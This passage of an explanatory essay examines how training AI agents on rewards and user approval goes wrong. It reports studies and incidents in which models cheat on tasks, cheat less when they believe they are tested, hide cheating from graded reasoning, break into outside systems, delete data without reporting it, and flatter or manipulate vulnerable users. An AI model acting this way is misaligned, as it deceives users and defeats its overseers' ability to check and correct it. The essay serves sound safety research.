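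The researchers then trained the model on human feedback in ordinary conversations. It behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked as an agent. The feedback had corrected only the kind of behaviour that people were rating. Telling the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in these tasks worked better. The model still cheated, but the cheating mostly stopped leading to other misbehaviour.

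In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model on 80 environments it could cheat in. They consider the resulting model a plausible picture of what training might produce without Anthropic's significant efforts to prevent cheating. In simulated tests, the model attacked other organisations' computers to steal an answer key and was willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never carried out such attacks.

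The same model seemed aligned when a test had no clear grader or when misbehaving would earn no reward. One of the researchers commented that it is very hard to tell from ordinary tests of behaviour that anything is wrong. But the team found no sign that the model was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research, and it didn't seem to seek reward beyond the current task. Ordinary tests can therefore miss a serious problem, though these results are not evidence of an agent that plans over months to avoid correction.

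Tolerating small cases of gaming may also be risky. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that training a version of GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks with minor harm raised its rate of successful cheating on tasks with serious harm from 28 to 78 percent. The tasks were synthetic and had similar structures, so cheating might spread less readily between real jobs. Still, the result gives developers a reason to fix small cheats before users complain about them.

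Correction can make a problem harder to see. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analysed a small training run in which the process that scored the model had access to its written reasoning. According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

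Suppose the model cheated 100 times at the start and 126 times at the end, in line with the 26 percent increase. The number of cheats it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the admitted cheats would think training was reducing cheating. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about constant, which suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

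The run wasn't part of a released model, but similar accidents have affected models meant for use. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says that Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8 percent of episodes. It was at least the second such incident at the company. Developers can avoid this by keeping the reasoning out of the reward, but the accidents show that a company can fail at this even when it knows the risk.

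Models can also cheat less when they believe someone is measuring their behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative test in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task designed to tempt it. This fell to 7 percent when the prompt added that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the same addition, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

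In other tasks, peralice first thought the grader had wrongly reported some cheats, because Fable 5.2's account of its work seemed honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in that account differed from the ones in its code. An ordinary user, with less time and less reason to check, could easily have given the work a good rating.

*Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro also changed how much it gamed tasks depending on what it believed about oversight and the grader's ability. A low rate of cheating in an announced test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. The finding also suggests that a model may cheat less if it expects reliable checks. Those checks would have to continue after release and cover more than the user's satisfaction.

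### Harm that nobody can undo

Noticing a mistake helps little if a single action has already done the damage. In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The team might be able to rebuild the file or restore a copy, but lowering the agent's reward wouldn't bring it back. It would only teach the agent to avoid similar deletions.

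People can also take months to discover a serious incident. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, but the search missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that case, even though it happened in a test of hacking ability and the company had kept records. Changing a reward function that late may prevent another break-in but can't reverse one that has already happened.

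An assistant could do comparable harm even if it isn't especially capable. If it tells someone with a badly damaged knee to run, a single run could cause a permanent injury. The user can give a rating of 1 that evening, and her feedback may protect other users, but it comes too late to prevent her own injury. To prevent the first injury, the developers would have to discover the danger in testing, restrict what the assistant can recommend, or require someone to approve risky advice beforehand, as MONA does.

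## Can the agent influence the people who correct it?

The health assistant's user rates it once a week, but it talks to her every day. By the time she rates it, it has praised or nagged her, told her how her training is going and chosen which of her figures to show her. In two-level reward adjustment, her rating determines what the assistant earns reward for. The assistant can therefore do better by helping her more or by changing how she judges its help.

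### Steering what it learns to want

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their reward function while they act. In its example, a child can ask either its mother or its father which career to pursue, and adopts the answer as its reward function. Banking is easy and earns a reward of 10, while medicine is hard and earns 1.

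| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| Each answers independently, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | 100% | 0% |

When the parents agree, the learning process is uninfluenceable, because a fact about the family determines the reward function and asking only reveals it. When the child knows that its mother will say banker and its father will say doctor, it chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask, and it learns nothing from the answer. This process is riggable, which means the agent's actions change the reward function it can expect to end up with.

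Independent answers are an intermediate case. The child can't make banking more likely on average, so the process isn't riggable, but if the parents disagree, its choice still decides its career. Armstrong and colleagues show with a chess example that this can also go wrong. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black, and the agent earns reward for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns reward when its opponent wins. Either way, the reward is equally likely to favour White or Black. The agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

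An agent will even give up reward to rig the process. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 point whichever career follows, so a banker gets 9 instead of 10 and a doctor gets 0 instead of 1. A child that asks its mother still becomes a banker and gets 9, while one that asks its father becomes a doctor and gets 1. An agent that maximises reward under whichever function it ends up with will therefore ask its mother.

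The agent may also avoid asking at all. Armstrong and colleagues simulated an agent on a small grid, with money in one direction and a stethoscope in another. Both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. Until it asked, the agent treated each career as equally likely to be right, so it valued the money at 5 points. It went straight for the money and expected 4.9 points after a small penalty for moving. Judged by the answer it had avoided, it scored −0.1. The health assistant could skip the weekly survey after a bad week. It could also ask what the user cares about just after a pleasant walk, when she is likely to name something it finds easy to provide.

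Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs, and Silver and Sutton's scheme depends on such modifications. An agent that judged the future by its present reward function would have no incentive to steer towards an easier one, but it might resist correction instead. If the whole system's goal is user satisfaction, as in Silver and Sutton's footnote, the agent has a more direct incentive to influence the user, because any change in her that raises her ratings counts as success.

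### Preferences that the agent can change

The parents in that example have fixed opinions, but what a user wants can change, partly because of what the agent does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one is worth −100 to him. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one is worth 100.

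If a day without conspiracy theories is worth 0, showing Bob one every day has a discounted value of −100 + 100γ / (1 − γ). This is positive whenever γ is above 0.5, and at a γ of 0.9 it is 800. An agent with the long horizon that Silver and Sutton want would therefore convert Bob, who would then rate the agent highly.

The same numbers could describe a user who hates her first visit to the gym and loves every visit after it. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. Allowing the gym but not the conspiracy theories therefore requires a judgement that the rewards don't contain.

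Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose preferences an agent should satisfy, and find a problem with each.

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The agent converts Bob, because he soon approves |
| The person's at the end | The agent converts Bob even if it looks only one step ahead |
| The person's at the start | If Bob already believes in conspiracies, the agent keeps him that way |
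| Those the person would have had without the agent | The agent can't help people reach better preferences than they would have reached alone |
| The person's at each moment, with all influence on them forbidden | The agent may have to do almost nothing |
| The person's at this moment, ignoring the future | The agent can still use quick forms of influence, and it is less capable |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and satisfying it may still change the person |
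| All the sets the person might come to have, none of which may prefer inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

Using the preferences people start with can also harm them, though it seems the safest choice for Bob. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him to write poetry and keeps him writing it after he has come to hate it.

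Changing the agent's horizon doesn't solve the problem either. A shorter horizon removes influence that takes time to produce reward, such as converting Bob. But clickbait works immediately, and only an agent that looks further ahead will take into account that clickbait reduces the user's trust.

These examples show that no simple formula gives the answer people want in every case, not that acceptable behaviour is impossible. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wants change, even without a theory of how to do it. But friends don't usually get a reward every time someone's opinion of them improves, so it matters what agents learn when agents are rewarded this way.

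### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model held new conversations and then learned from their ratings. The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts in four settings.

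| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | The enjoyable experience that followed | To leave out the risks |
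| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The original model almost never behaved this way, except in some of the advice conversations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with only 2 percent of users rewarding such encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them to take drugs, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently earns the most reward. Suppose a thumbs-up is worth 1 point and a thumbs-down −1. Among 100 users, giving everyone appropriate advice earns 98 − 2 = 96 points, encouraging everyone earns 2 − 98 = −96, and treating the two groups differently earns 100.

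The targeting of vulnerable users would be almost invisible in an average rating, and standard tests did not detect it either. The model trained with a user population that was 2 percent vulnerable scored no worse than the original on tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The background information for vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also occurred without those hints.

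Williams and colleagues had instructed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would, though it does show that a few can be enough to cause harm. It also doesn't test manipulation that builds up over months, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

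In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to compete for an audience. Each model wrote sales pitches, election messages or social media posts, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between pairs of these messages. The models then learned from the winning messages. Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful.

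The largest increase was in disinformation in social media posts by Qwen3-8B, which rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts after training. The trained model won 57.5 percent of contests against the original. The other model, Llama-3.1-8B, also won more often after training, but the share of its posts containing disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent, so competing for approval doesn't always make a model less honest.

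The abstract makes the result for sales sound stronger than it was. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 percent rise was also relative, from 2.28 percent of pitches to 2.60 percent. Still, the persuasive skill carried over to real people, who chose the trained model's product description in 520 of 925 cases when asked which of two would make them more likely to buy.

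Developers are also building better simulated users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a particular person will react to the next item they see. Its training data came from 636 million recorded reactions by 2.5 million users of a platform. An agent that practised on such a simulator could learn what influences people without annoying real users with its early mistakes.

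### Training on real approval

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta used heart reactions from people talking to the company's chatbot to train a program that predicts which answers will get a heart. They added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They then tested versions with heart weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

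Hearts rose by 9.7 percent at a weight of 0.1 and by 28 percent at 0.3. People give hearts to about one message in a thousand, so a 28 percent rise is roughly three more hearts per ten thousand messages. The clearest change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Optimising too hard for hearts produced repeated endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often give a heart when a conversation is ending.

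Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the model kept its helpfulness and safety, but in their detailed results both scores fell when hearts had any weight, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The program that predicted hearts also penalised some justified refusals, because people rarely like being refused. This was a mild form of the pressure in Williams and colleagues' study, although no one here was deceived in the way their simulated users were.

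A stronger case was OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory and included more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

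The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It trusted the favourable results over the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

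The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew from usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company then added sycophancy to its release tests and said it would block future releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials looked good.

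OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so their exact contribution is unknown. But the episode happened in a product that 500 million people were using each week. It also shows that user approval can distort both a model's training and the decisions of the people running it. The ratings helped to make the model sycophantic, and OpenAI then released it because users had reacted favourably.

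### Whether people notice

A defender of Silver and Sutton's scheme can reply that people notice and resent manipulation, so an agent that manipulates them will lose more in ratings than it gains.

People noticed GPT-4o's flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine, and wrote, "That's not refinement. That's manipulation." OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after starting to release it. The correction succeeded because people read complaints and examined the model's behaviour. An algorithm that adjusted the reward to get more thumbs-up might have kept the flattery.

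An experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a less reassuring answer. In it, 200 people shopped with the help of a chatbot. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see whether a product met it. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on ratings given immediately after the conversation, and half used one trained on ratings given after the outcome was known. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought a product then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

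| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the facts | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the facts | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots before they learned the facts. The one trained on immediate ratings learned to exaggerate good features and play down bad ones, and on average its users would have been better off buying nothing. When those users learned the facts, their ratings fell sharply. People resent being misled, but in this experiment they didn't notice until someone told them.

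Resentment therefore protects people best when they learn the truth soon and still want what they wanted before. A traveller whose booking doesn't exist will find out at the airport. If the chatbot mentions the weather to talk a traveller out of her trip, she may never realise that was the reason. Bob won't complain about becoming a conspiracy theorist, because by then he likes being one.

### Remedies

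The chatbot that did better in Liang and colleagues' experiment had learned from delayed feedback. Waiting for real outcomes during training would be slow and could harm people, so the researchers simulated the outcomes. One language model played a shopper who talked to the chatbot and decided whether to buy a product. A simulator then worked out whether the product met her needs, and the simulated shopper gave a rating only after that. The simulator can ignore what the chatbot said about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. The chatbot also improved on general tests of truthfulness, although its training had covered only shopping.

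This is good evidence that delayed feedback helps with false beliefs. But a shopper can check a television's resolution in a minute, while a health assistant's user may not know for years whether its coaching was good for her. Delayed feedback also doesn't help with changed preferences, because Bob would give it after his conversion. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, describes a plan to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which has the same limit.

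Another remedy is to use ratings from people the agent hasn't dealt with. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who will judge it, so it can't target the gullible ones and can use only tricks that work on raters in general. But they don't consider such raters safe either. They cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which training on human ratings led models to mislead outside raters about factual and coding questions.

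Williams and colleagues tested something close to this remedy, using another language model as an outside judge to remove conversations it rated harmful from the training data. This often reduced the harm but sometimes changed its form. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to steer people away from booking, which was harder for the judge to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples worked less well. Even when these made up three quarters of the training data, they didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, but they improved the model's scores on standard tests, so it looked safer than it was.

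Combining many users' ratings is easier than hiring outsiders, but it may not protect a small minority. Williams and colleagues' model learned from all its users together and still targeted 2 percent of them. Outsiders can protect vulnerable users only if they read those users' conversations, which raises a privacy problem when the conversations are about health.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that, in theory, completely removes the agent's incentive to influence its own reward. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, it can write in the envelope itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if it were told instead to maximise the reward that person would have written had the agent never been switched on. In their grid world, an agent built on this principle went straight to the right career without pointless or evasive behaviour.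 But the researchers had specified exactly what would have happened without the agent, which nobody can do for a user's next five years. The agent would also ignore the user's complaints about anything it had actually done, and those complaints are the main reason for letting her adjust the reward.

Independent measurements are more practical. Han and colleagues' rewards for helpfulness and safety came from separate raters, and OpenAI's main reward signal had kept sycophancy in check until the update weakened that signal. Both cases suggest that an independent signal can limit how much an agent pursues approval, provided developers give it enough weight. Neither these cases nor the experiments with simulated users tested a measurement of how users fared over months.

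In the health assistant example, a physiotherapist who has never used the assistant could watch the user climb the stairs and examine her knee every three months. Praise from the assistant wouldn't change the physiotherapist's findings, and a poor result could override a year of high ratings. But the user could still stop going. If the assistant persuaded her that the stairs had never mattered, it would no longer have to pass the test, so someone other than the user and the assistant would need to ask why she had cancelled it.
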